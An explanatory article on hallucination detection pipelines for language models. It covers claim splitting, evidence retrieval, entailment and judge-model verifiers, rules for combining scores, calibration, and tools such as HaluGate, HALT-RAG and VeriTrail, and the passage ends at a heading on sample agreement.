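# Hallucination detection pipelines for language models: how answers are scored, how the scores lower confidence, and how accuracy is tested

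## What a hallucination detection pipeline does

In work on language models, a hallucination is content in a model's answer that is false, or that its source does not support, but that is presented as if it were sound. Machine translation researchers used the word in the 2000s for one way their systems failed, and it became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some computer scientists dislike the term because it makes an ordinary error sound like a mental lapse. These errors occur because a language model writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and a likely continuation is not necessarily true.

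A hallucination detection pipeline takes an answer from a language model and returns a score for how likely the answer is to be false or unsupported. The method or model that assigns the score is called the detector. A larger system usually uses the score to lower its confidence in the answer, then decides whether to show the answer, withhold it, look for more evidence or ask a person.

A hypothetical company uses an assistant to answer staff questions from its policy documents. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are hallucinated, meaning that each contains at least one statement that is false or that the documents do not support. These answers read as smoothly as the rest, so employees can't easily tell them apart. Air Canada had the same problem with its customer support chatbot, which told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow such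 claims after travel, and in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay him damages. Checking the chatbot's answer against the policy could have caught the error.

### One answer, from question to decision

An employee asks a policy assistant how much unused annual leave carries over into the next year. The assistant finds the leave policy in the document library and gives the language model the relevant passage and the question. The passage allows five days, which the employee must take by 31 March. In its finished answer, the model gives the correct deadline but wrongly writes that the employee can carry over ten days.

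The detector next scores the answer. It splits the answer into claims, which are single checkable statements. Here there are two, the number of days and the deadline. It then checks whether the passage entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is true. The passage entails the deadline but contradicts the claim of ten days. Suppose the detector scores the deadline at 0.05 and the number of days at 0.82, and gives the whole answer the score of its worst claim. The hallucination score, h, is then 0.82.

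The company still has to convert the 0.82 into a probability, because a raw score of 0.82 doesn't guarantee that 82 in 100 such answers are hallucinated. It looks at earlier answers that its staff checked by hand. Of those with scores near 0.82, 60% were hallucinated, so the converted figure is 0.60.

The figure now goes to the confidence system, the part of the application that merges several signals into one estimate that an answer is right. Other signals, such as how closely the retrieved passage matched the question, had put that estimate at 0.90. One crude rule multiplies 0.90 by the chance that the answer is not hallucinated, 0.40, and gets 0.36. The estimate has dropped by 0.54, and this drop is the penalty. (The rule is crude because it can count the same doubt twice, if the detector and the other signals rest on the same evidence.)

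Finally, the system decides whether to show the draft. The company has set a confidence threshold of 0.70, and the assistant shows only answers that meet it. The first draft fails because its confidence is 0.36. The assistant could abstain, which means declining to answer, or pass the question to the personnel department. In this case it searches again and writes a second draft with the correct five days. That draft scores 0.04 and goes to the employee.

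*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) describes much the same sequence for the Canadian bank CIBC, where both authors work. In one example, a model answers that the Bank of Canada intends to raise interest rates and reports a confidence of 0.65. They treat that score as low enough to trigger a search or a verification step before a user sees the answer. In another, the model gives the central bank's policy rate as 4.25%, and the system retrieves a current figure of 5.00% and flags the mismatch.

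Those two examples use quite different kinds of signal, and a builder who combines signals has to check whether each one rises or falls with risk. The score h always rises with risk, starting from 0 at the safest end. Many tools report the reverse. A model's stated confidence falls as risk rises, and so does any score that a tool labels "faithfulness" or "groundedness". Entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens or possible meanings, rises with risk, as h does. Pesaranghader and Li give an example in which a model assigns "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1, for an entropy of about 0.90. That entropy is a mild warning, whereas the same number would be reassuring as a stated confidence. If a builder forgets to reverse a score that falls with risk, the pipeline will hold back sound answers and show hallucinated ones. When a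 tool's score s runs from 0 to 1 with 1 as safe, the builder can reverse it by taking h = 1 − s.

### The terms for a detector's successes and errors

Suppose the company flags every answer whose h is above a threshold, then has people check all 1,000 answers. The result might look like this.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
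| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The 80 flagged hallucinations are true positives. The 90 sound answers that the detector flagged are false positives, and the 20 hallucinations it missed are false negatives. Both errors are easy to make when the detector is a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis point out in *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* that a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge, or shares the biases of the model it grades, may approve an invented claim or reject a correct one.

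Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, here 80 of 170, or 47%. So this detector finds most of the hallucinated answers, but more than half of the answers it flags are sound. This is largely because of the base rate, the share of all answers that are hallucinated. At a base rate of 10%, there are 900 sound answers alongside the 100 hallucinated ones, so a detector that wrongly flags only a tenth of the sound answers still raises 90 false alarms.

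Recall and precision both change when the threshold moves. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random sound one, with ties counting as half. The policy assistant's answers form 90,000 such pairs (100 times 900). If the hallucinated answer has the higher score in 76,500 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A result well below 0.5 often means that the score is reversed, with higher values for sound answers.

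AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers it gives an 80% chance of being right are right. Pesaranghader and Li give an example of a group of answers with an average confidence of 0.92, of which only 75% are correct, a gap of 0.17. The pipeline includes the conversion step because a detector can rank answers very well and still have gaps of this size.

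Abstention is declining to answer, and coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. If the policy assistant abstains on all 170 flagged questions, its coverage falls to 83%. Among the 830 answers it still gives, 20 are hallucinated, which lowers the hallucination rate from 10% to 2.4%. However, the assistant also withholds 90 sound answers.

The same trade-off arises before any detector is involved, because a model can itself decline to answer, though common ways of scoring tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on closed-book factual questions, which a model must answer without looking anything up. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, so counting only correct answers would show an improvement, even though its net accuracy score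 was slightly lower.

### Detection, prevention and benchmarking

Detection scores a particular answer after a model has written it. Two related activities share much of its vocabulary but are distinct from it.

Prevention changes how the model generates answers, for example by giving it relevant documents, rewriting its instructions or training it further. The policy assistant already retrieves the leave policy, which is a form of prevention, but the model still wrote "ten days". Detection can guide prevention. Pesaranghader and Li want every flag to lead to a diagnosis of whether the fault lies with the model, the data or the context, since the remedies differ. They argue that retraining a model because it repeats an outdated fact is wasteful when the system could retrieve the current one.

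Benchmarking measures a model's average rate of hallucination on a fixed set of questions. The company could use a benchmark to estimate that about 100 in 1,000 answers will be bad, but not to identify the answer about annual leave as one of them. The average is still useful for choosing between models and roughly estimating a base rate, if the test resembles the work the model will do.

A reported hallucination rate often does not measure how many of a model's answers contain a falsehood. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for that model, lists a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The table does not describe the test, but the benchmark most likely counts false statements by the model about what it can do, rather than all falsehoods in its answers. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI reports that Astra was three times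 less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, and 12.2 is about three times 4.2. Such statements are a narrow class of error, and not the one that a policy assistant's users would worry about most.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the 4.2% figure. OpenAI says its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning across settings for how much the model reasons, and a customer may use a different setting. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the model's technical document does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. OpenAI has since released a successor, which it presents in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so the figure no longer describes its newest model.

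OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of factual errors in the ordinary sense. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, then measured how often a new model made any error in those conversations and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than Sol on both counts. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they provoke hallucinations, and it warns that the error rates should be much higher than in everyday use. A company could therefore use this test to rank the two models, but not to estimate its own base rate of errors.

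Even on everyday traffic, the error rate depends on whether one counts claims or responses. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, published at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, gives both rates for four models. For the model labelled gpt-5-main, 9.6% of claims were incorrect, while 11.6% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The choice of unit can also change which model ranks higher. The older model o3 did marginally better than GPT-4o by claims (12.7% incorrect against 12.9%) but worse by responses (22.0% against 20.6%). The policy assistant's base rate of 10% is per answer, and its rate per claim would be different.

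### Faithfulness and factual correctness

The definition of hallucination covers content that is false and content that a source does not support. These two problems usually occur together, as they did with the ten days of leave. But content can have only one of them, so a builder has to decide which one the detector should look for.

An answer is faithful if a given source or reference supports everything in it, and factually correct if it is true of the world, regardless of the source. Suppose the travel policy in the company's library sets the mileage allowance at 40 cents per kilometre, but the finance department raised it to 45 cents last month and nobody replaced the document. If an employee asks for the rate and the assistant answers 40 cents, the answer is faithful to the policy document but factually incorrect.

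Now suppose another employee asks how to claim expenses for a trip to Lisbon. The policy tells staff to claim in local currency. The assistant repeats this and adds that the local currency in Portugal is the euro. The addition is true, but it is unsupported because no document in the library mentions Portugal or the euro.

A detector that compares answers with the library will pass the mileage answer and flag the Lisbon one. A detector that checks answers against the finance department's live records and a good encyclopedia will do the opposite. Both detectors are working as designed, and tuning will not turn one into the other because they use different evidence.

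For the policy assistant, faithfulness is the sensible target. The company wants answers it can trace to a written rule, and it would rather tolerate an occasional flag on a harmless remark about the euro than let the model supply rules from memory. However, the detector does not catch outdated documents, so somebody has to keep the library up to date. A general chatbot that answers trivia without documents has no source to be faithful to, so factual correctness is the only target left.

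The same distinction matters when reading the research. Bestetti and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of detection methods and classed 37 as concerned with factuality, 12 with faithfulness and one with both. The review excluded methods that need a source document as input, so these counts don't show how much research there is on faithfulness overall. The excluded methods are also the ones the policy assistant needs most. The review defines faithfulness more broadly than the definition above, including whether an answer follows the user's instructions and is internally consistent. A detector that does well at faithfulness in that sense may never have compared an answer with a document.

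The choice of target also determines how to test a detector fairly. If the company tests its document-checking detector on answers that people have labelled true or false, the mileage answer will count as a miss and the Lisbon answer as a false alarm, even though the detector was right about whether the documents supported each answer.

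## Checking an answer against source documents

When an assistant answers from documents, a detector can compare the answer with those documents. This usually takes four steps: split the answer into claims, find evidence for each claim, judge whether the evidence supports it, and combine the verdicts into one score. FActScore (Min et al., 2023), an early example, split model-written biographies into short facts and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. Later detectors follow the same steps but carry out each one in quite different ways.

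Each step works on the output of the one before, so an early mistake usually reaches the final score.

### Splitting the answer into claims

A detector that compares the whole answer with the source at once, instead of splitting it into claims, tends to miss one wrong detail among several correct ones. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) compared the two approaches on summaries of news articles. Both used the same entailment model, a classifier that estimates how likely a passage is to entail a statement, contradict it or do neither. On whole summaries, the model caught 52% of the unfaithful ones, with a precision of 83%. The researchers' own detector, HallDetect, runs the model on one claim at a time and caught 96% to 100%, with a precision of 58% to 64%. The difference can't be attributed to splitting alone,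 because HallDetect also searches the article in pieces of several sizes and flags a summary for a single contradicted claim.

Most builders use a language model to split the answer into claims. HallDetect does this with one model call per answer, but many splitters work sentence by sentence, sometimes with several calls per sentence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives three requirements for a good split: the answer must entail every claim taken from it, the claims must cover everything verifiable in the answer, and each claim must keep the context it needs.

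These requirements pull against each other. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four splitters on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. With a splitter called VeriScore, the answers entailed 99% of the claims, but the claims covered only 56% of the verifiable details. Another, DnD, covered 92% of the details, but the answers entailed only 89% of its claims, and it turned many opinions and other unverifiable remarks into claims as well. The researchers' own splitter, Claimify, managed 99% and 88%. (They also designed the tests, and the same model, GPT-4o, did both the splitting and most of the marking.)

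Suppose the policy assistant writes, "Staff who joined before 2020 may carry over ten days with their manager's approval." If the splitter drops "who joined before 2020", the claim applies to all staff, which contradicts the policy, and the detector raises a false alarm. If the splitter drops "with their manager's approval" and the policy in fact requires a director's approval, the detector never checks the one detail that is wrong. The second mistake is worse because the detector finds no problem in any claim it receives, so the error goes unnoticed.

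A language model used as a splitter can also hide an error by correcting it, for example by replacing a wrong figure in the answer with the right one when it writes the claim. HallDetect therefore instructs the splitter to copy the answer's own words.

Lost context is a common problem when an answer is split into claims, particularly with pronouns. "They may carry it over" cannot be checked without knowing what "they" and "it" refer to. Oukelmoun and colleagues name detached pronouns as the main bottleneck in their pipeline because they produce false contradictions. Good splitters rarely make this mistake. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text. Claimify discards a sentence if the context does not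 settle what it means. That prevents bad claims, but the builder then has to decide what to do about the unchecked sentences.

It is less clear how small the claims should be. "California and New York banned plastic bags" contains two claims, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could keep dividing until reaching "California exists". An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a statement with several parts was left whole, the verifier often accepted it on evidence for only some of the parts. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), however, reports that forcing claims into a fixed schema of who, what, when, where, why and how lowered accuracy by up to 27.6 points compared with asking a model directly, while splitting them into a variable number of small facts lowered it by at most 7.4 points. So a builder should test a splitter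 against no splitting, especially if the answers are short.

### Finding the evidence

Checking an answer against the passages the assistant already retrieved to write it takes the least computation, but those passages may be the wrong ones. If a permanent employee asks about leave and the assistant retrieves the policy for contractors, the answer will agree perfectly with the wrong document. A new search for each claim may find the right document but takes more computation.

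Even with the right document, the verifier may not receive the relevant part, because many small verifiers accept only about 8,000 tokens and contracts often run to 15,000 or more. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a test from 337 long documents, averaging about 17,500 tokens, and inserted false content into half of the answers. A detector with an 8,000-token limit cut off part of the input in 95% of cases and had a recall of 0.06. A version with a 32,000-token limit had a recall of 0.55.

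When the evidence was missing, this detector mostly let the false content through, rather than raising false alarms by marking claims as unsupported. Apparently it had learned to mark visible conflicts, and the conflicting text was gone. Builders can't assume that a verifier will fail safely when a document is missing, and should test that case.

Processing time rose from 2.1 milliseconds for 512 tokens to 63 milliseconds for 24,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues describe the model's performance on short documents as comparable to that of the 8,000-token detector, but its score for marking individual tokens was noticeably lower, at 0.53 against 0.62. Even with a recall of 0.55, the model missed almost half of the false content.

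The alternative is to cut the document into chunks and check each claim against every chunk. This fails when the evidence spans a boundary, for example when one section grants ten days and a later one limits them to senior staff. HallDetect reduces the problem by cutting each document five ways, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces. That makes 31 chunks, so an answer with five claims needs up to 155 checks, though each takes only one pass through a small model.

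A large language model can also select the relevant sentences, but it too can leave out necessary context. Metropolitansky and Larson give an example in a second paper, *VeriTrail* (2025). To check the claim that Nike's clothing units had declined in North America, the model selected the sentence about the decline but not the heading "North America" several lines above it. The verifier then rejected the correct claim because the evidence did not name the region.

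Evidence should also match the individual claim. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied 399 complicated rumours from Twitter, split into 1,169 smaller claims. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Without splitting, a language model judged the rumours with an F1 of 0.56. When each small claim came with its own evidence and a correct verdict, F1 rose to 0.63. With matched evidence but verdicts predicted by a model, it was about 0.59. With predicted verdicts and all the evidence repeated after every small claim, it fell to about 0.44. Rumours are harder to check than answers about a leave policy, but these results suggest that splitting an answer can make checking less accurate if the verifier gets the same documents for every claim.

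### Judging support

The verifier's evidence may entail a claim, contradict it or not mention it. HallDetect scores the claim by taking the highest probability of entailment in any chunk and subtracting the highest probability of contradiction in any chunk. If the best chunk supports the 31 March deadline at 0.97 and the highest probability of contradiction is 0.01, the deadline scores 0.96. The claim of ten days might get 0.03 − 0.95 = −0.92. The remark that Portugal uses the euro, which no policy mentions, might get 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02. The score therefore separates contradicted claims, which fall well below zero, from unmentioned ones, which stay close to zero.

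Detectors differ in how they treat claims that the source does not mention. The detector in *JointCQ* (2025) searches for evidence and counts claims it cannot verify as not hallucinated, while VeriTrail rejects any claim for which it finds no evidence. The stricter rule is better for the policy assistant because the policies would not mention an invented benefit.

A verifier may also decline to give a verdict. Akhter and colleagues compared a verifier that answered "unverified" for 35% of the small claims with one that did so for 16%. The first was much less accurate on the small claims, but the verdicts on whole rumours were almost the same. They conclude that declining harms the final verdict less than a confident mistake does. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the first verifier's results varied widely from run to run.

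A checker also needs a standard for how strong the support must be. VeriTrail accepts a claim if a careful reader would naturally infer it from the text without outside knowledge. GPT-4o, the model applying this standard, did not always follow it. It inferred that a character in a novel was married to a man from her eagerness to reunite with him. It also accepted that NATO had supplied weapons to Ukraine, on evidence that only its member states had done so. In both cases, GPT-4o mentioned the gap in its written reasoning but still accepted the claim.

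#### Three kinds of verifier

Small entailment models are the cheapest option. HallDetect's has 435 million parameters and needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory. (Comparing embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, is cheaper still, but it measures likeness more than support.)

Token detectors take the documents, the question and the whole answer together, and mark each token of the answer as supported or not. They don't need claim splitting, so they avoid its errors. *LettuceDetect* (2025) is a widely copied example that runs on a small model. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how strongly the retrieved documents influenced each token inside a language model, on the theory that invented tokens depend less on the documents. This requires access to the model's internal workings. Marking tokens can't catch omissions, because missing information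 has no token to mark. For example, if a policy requires a manager's approval and the answer leaves that out, every word in the answer may still be in the policy.

Large judge models take the evidence, the claim and written instructions, and return a verdict, usually with reasons. They are the most flexible option, and the most accurate when the model is strong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 general language models with MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to check claims. The study used examples from 14 benchmarks, with corrected labels, and scored each model by macro F1, the average of its F1 scores on supported and unsupported claims. MiniCheck scored 81.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without worked examples in its instructions, scored 86.0. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of about MiniCheck's size, scored 67.2, so specialized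 training added about 14 points. MiniCheck fell furthest behind on claims that required several steps of reasoning. Current judge models are much stronger than those in the study, so the gap has probably grown.

Small language models work poorly as judges. When Oukelmoun and colleagues used compressed models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge news summaries, F1 ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 depending on the model. HallDetect, which used the same models only to split the text, scored between 0.73 and 0.77.

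The times below come from *Token-Level Truth*, a December 2025 post by vLLM, an open-source project for running language models. The post promotes a token detector, so its figures for judges may be somewhat high.

| | Small entailment model | Token detector | Large judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One passage and one claim | Documents, question and whole answer | Any text, with instructions |
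| Output | Probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neither | A score for each token | A verdict, usually with reasons |
| Typical time | 18 ms per check | 45 ms, rising to 365 ms for 16,000 tokens | 2–5 seconds |
| Main weakness | Long passages and multi-step reasoning | Omissions; gives no reason for a mark | Cost and delay |

### Combining the claim scores

Suppose an answer about parental leave contains five claims, and the verifier gives them support probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.12. The last claim is very likely unsupported. The hallucination score h is 1 minus the combined support, so how risky the answer looks depends on how the builder combines the five probabilities.

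| Rule | Combined support | h |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported (4 of 5) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.91 |

If the company flags answers with h above 0.5, the first three rules let this answer through.

The mean and the share of claims supported describe how good an answer is overall. They suit a monthly quality report, or a system that deletes bad sentences and keeps the rest. They are a bad basis for withholding an answer, because adding supported claims raises both scores without removing a false one. Fifteen more claims scored at 0.95, for example, would raise the mean to about 0.90.

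The minimum suits a rule such as "withhold the answer if any claim is unsupported", which is what the policy assistant needs. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) uses a version that scores each sentence by its best-supporting document, then scores the answer by its worst-supported sentence. *JointCQ* applies the same idea to yes-or-no verdicts, so a sentence fails if any of its claims fails, and the answer fails if any of its sentences fails. However, *JointCQ* assigns claims to sentences by similarity, so a failed claim that doesn't closely enough resemble any sentence is left out of the result.

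A system that needs the probability that the entire answer is supported can multiply the support probabilities of its claims, provided that the claims are independent. The product falls quickly as answers get longer. If every claim has a support probability of 0.95, the product is 0.77 for five claims, 0.36 for twenty and 0.08 for fifty. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of ten steps at 80% each, for a product of 11%.

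Part of this drop is justified, because a longer answer has more claims that could be wrong. But the same verifier usually checks an answer's claims against the same passages, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If twenty claims at 0.95 were either all supported or all unsupported, the chance that the whole answer was supported would be 0.95, rather than the product, 0.36. With accurate claim probabilities, this chance can never exceed the lowest claim probability, and it will often lie between that and the product. A company that uses the product with a fixed threshold may withhold long answers simply because they are long.

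Answer length also affects the minimum score. If the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of sound claims, it will wrongly flag about 10% of sound answers with five claims and 33% of those with twenty. One remedy is to set a separate threshold for long answers.

Other rules fall in between. The geometric mean corrects the product for the number of claims, and it drops when any one claim is very weak. HallDetect applies it to its own claim scores, but sets h to 1 if any claim scores zero or below. *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (2025) tested several rules and found that taking the maximum, which is the score of the best-supported sentence, worked badly when an answer mixed true and false sentences. The harmonic mean gave the best results overall.

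### HaluGate

HaluGate, the detector in the vLLM post, is built for speed. It sits between the user and the language model. A small classifier first decides whether the request is a factual question, which takes about 12 milliseconds. Other requests, such as a request for a poem, skip the check. If the question is factual and the system has documents or tool results to compare with the answer, HaluGate runs the full check. If it has neither, HaluGate adds a warning that the answer is unverified.

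In the post's main example, a database lookup gives the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres, but the model answers 1950 and 500 metres. A token detector modelled on LettuceDetect marks the tokens it scores above 0.8 and joins neighbouring ones into spans, here "1950" and "500 meters". An entailment model then compares each span with the database result. It labels a contradiction as high severity and an unmentioned detail as medium. If the source entails the span, HaluGate drops the flag. The operator can log the result, add a warning or block the answer.

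On its own, the token detector has an F1 of 59%. vLLM reports that it misses nearly half of all hallucinated content and that a third of its flags are wrong. The post gives no accuracy figure for the whole pipeline, but the entailment model can only remove wrong flags, not add ones the token detector missed. Even if it removed every wrong flag and kept every right one, recall would stay at roughly 53% and F1 would reach only about 69%. The first classifier, which was 96.4% accurate on validation data, can only lower recall further, because a factual question that it mistakes for a creative one isn't checked.

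vLLM reports a typical total time of 76 milliseconds, and 162 in the slowest 1% of cases. These totals must be for short documents, because the same post says the token detector alone takes 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens of documents and 365 for 16,000. The post also says the first classifier improves efficiency by 72.2% when 35% of requests are non-factual, but it doesn't explain how skipping about a third of the work could save so much. HaluGate is still far faster than a large judge and would suit the policy assistant as a first filter, but it misses too much to be the only one.

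### HALT-RAG

In *HALT-RAG*, Goswami and Kurra (2025) have a classifier learn the combination rule. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved documents.) Their system cuts the source and the answer into windows of 320 tokens and runs two ready-made entailment models on the pairs. It keeps the highest and average probabilities from each model and adds simple measures such as text length and word overlap between source and answer. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, combines these into one probability that the answer is hallucinated.

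On HaluEval, a benchmark of sound and hallucinated texts, the system's F1 was 0.776 for summaries, 0.979 for question answering and 0.739 for dialogue. On summaries, F1 fell by 4.5 points without the entailment probabilities, 2.1 without the contradiction probabilities, 1.8 with one entailment model instead of two, and 1.3 without the length and overlap measures. Looking for support therefore helped more than looking for conflict, though Goswami and Kurra suspect that this partly reflects how the benchmark's false answers were produced.

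The question-answering result is probably too good to expect elsewhere. Goswami and Kurra attribute the result to short, self-contained examples. Text length is also one of the classifier's inputs, which would make the benchmark's false answers easier to detect if they tended to be longer than its true ones.

HALT-RAG's precision on summaries would be much lower at the policy assistant's base rate. HaluEval has about as many hallucinated texts as sound ones, and HALT-RAG caught 85% of the hallucinated texts and wrongly flagged about 34% of the sound ones. At the same rates, it would catch 85 of the 100 hallucinations among the assistant's 1,000 answers and wrongly flag about 310 of the 900 sound answers, so its precision would be 22% instead of the reported 71%.

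HALT-RAG can also set aside the cases where its confidence is lowest. Leaving out roughly a tenth of the summaries raised precision from 0.71 to 0.80. F1 hardly changed, which implies that recall fell from 0.85 to about 0.77. Goswami and Kurra did not test the system with irrelevant or badly retrieved documents. Its windows do not overlap, so it cannot detect an inconsistency that crosses from one to the next. A company would need its own labelled examples, since each task required a separately trained classifier and threshold.

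### VeriTrail and multi-step workflows

Some systems write several intermediate texts before the final answer. In GraphRAG, a Microsoft method for answering questions about large document collections, a language model extracts people, places and relationships, writes reports on groups of them, drafts partial answers from the reports, and merges those into a final answer. An error can enter at any stage, and comparing the final answer with the original documents may reveal the error but not the stage where it entered.

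VeriTrail uses Claimify to split the final answer into claims. It checks each claim first against the texts the model used to write the answer, then against the texts used to produce those, and so on back to the original documents. At each stage, one model call selects relevant sentences and another gives a verdict on the claim. To guard against invented evidence, the program numbers every sentence beforehand and discards any number the model returns that doesn't match a sentence.

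Microsoft's web page on the VeriTrail method traces an answer about China's car market. The final answer gave the difficulty of repairing electric car batteries as one reason for slow retail sales in China. The partial answer it was based on said only that such problems "may also contribute" to slow sales, so VeriTrail returned "not fully supported". It then went back another stage and found a report that batteries influenced the Chinese electric car market, which also didn't fully support the claim. After two such verdicts in a row, it stopped and identified the final answer as the likely origin of the error.

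In other cases, an intermediate text supports the claim but the material used to write that text does not, so the error probably began in the intermediate text. Across several versions of VeriTrail, the reports on groups of entities were the most common origin in GraphRAG, accounting for 41% of the errors that VeriTrail correctly caught and could trace. A builder could use such a figure to decide which stage to fix first.

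Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from GraphRAG's answers about 1,479 news articles. Some of their results are below, in percent. Recall is for the unsupported claims.

| Method | Books: macro F1 | Books: recall | News: macro F1 | News: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping at the first rejection | 74.0 | 86.5 | 76.6 | 89.8 |
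| VeriTrail, stopping after three in a row | 84.5 | 70.8 | 79.5 | 55.9 |
| Retrieved passages and a GPT-4o judge | 69.6 | 69.8 | 75.1 | 57.5 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 62.2 | 60.4 | 72.1 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the whole source | 61.1 | 31.2 | 49.8 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, given as much of the source as fits | 60.7 | 17.7 | 62.9 | 29.1 |

VeriTrail had the best macro F1 on both sets, but its results depend heavily on the stopping rule. Stopping at the first rejection catches most unsupported claims, but on the books only 44% of the rejected claims were actually unsupported. Waiting for three rejections raised that to 76% but missed more unsupported claims. The two judges that received a whole book caught few of the unsupported claims. Newer models handle long texts better, but a long context window alone does not remove the need to select evidence.

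Much of VeriTrail's lead comes from using a model to select evidence sentences carefully. When the researchers kept the tracing but replaced the model's selection with an ordinary similarity search, results fell below those of the simple retrieval method on the books, though they stayed above it on the news articles. A builder could adopt the model's selection step without the rest of VeriTrail.

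VeriTrail cost $0.90 to $2.12 per claim with GPT-4o, not far below the $1.65 to $2.41 for human annotators. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cost $0.09 to $0.14 per claim and still did better than simple retrieval with the same model. The policy assistant writes its answer in one step, so there are no intermediate texts to trace, and the expense would be hard to justify.

### Why a supported answer can still be false

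None of the methods so far checks whether the source is correct, so the assistant's outdated answer of 40 cents per kilometre passes. Oukelmoun and colleagues warn that HallDetect has the same limit and fear that a good score could create a false sense of security in medicine.

The confidence system should therefore not treat a support probability as the probability that a claim is true. Suppose the verifier assigns a 97% probability that a passage supports a claim, and one in ten passages in the library is out of date. If whether a passage supports the claim is unrelated to whether it is current, the chance that a current passage supports the claim is about 87%. A perfect verifier would raise this only to 90%, while removing every outdated passage would raise it to 97%.

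If the library keeps both the old and the new version of a policy, a detector that looks only for the best support does even worse, because it will accept 40 cents based on the old version and 45 based on the new one. HallDetect would be more likely to detect the conflict, since it also looks for the strongest contradiction, but it would then tend to flag both answers, including the correct one. The company can avoid this by recording when each version takes effect and searching only the versions in force on the relevant date.

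A language model may also have written the source. If it summarized the travel policy incorrectly, an answer can match the summary and still contradict the policy, so the detector should check the answer against the policy itself.

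## Scoring an answer when there is no source to check

A detector that compares answers with documents can't help when none of the documents cover the subject. Suppose an employee asks a company's policy assistant for Portugal's standard rate of value added tax. The rate is 23%, but no company policy mentions it, so the language model generates an answer from what it learned in training. The detector can then measure only how confident the model seems, which is related to whether the answer is true but doesn't guarantee it.

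The four main ways to measure this need different levels of access to the model. A company that uses a model through a provider's interface always gets the text. It may also get the probability of each token, although many providers withhold this. It almost never gets the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes to produce each token.

| | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Characteristic miss |
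|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | One short reply | Errors that the model also endorses when asked |
| Agreement among samples | Text | Several more answers and comparisons between them | Errors that the model repeats every time |
| Token probabilities | Probability of each chosen token | Almost none | Errors that the model writes with high probability |
| Probes | Internal activations, plus labelled examples for training | Usually well under a second | Errors unlike those in the training examples |

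### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to prompt the model for a confidence c between 0 and 1, either in the same reply as its answer or in a second one, and set h = 1 − c. A wrong answer of 21% with a stated confidence of 0.9 gets an h of only 0.1.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describe a version in which the model grades its finished answer as correct, uncertain or incorrect, and these grades are converted to confidence scores of 1, 0.5 or 0. Another version, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. This gives a finer scale than the round numbers models tend to state, but it requires access to token probabilities.

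In all these versions, the answer and the confidence come from the same knowledge, so a model that has learned the wrong tax rate will probably judge that rate correct when asked. On question-answering benchmarks, Bouchard and Chauhan found that asking a model to judge an answer did consistently worse than sampling or token probabilities, and Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenHalDet* that stated confidence was generally weaker than agreement among samples.

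### Agreement among repeated samples

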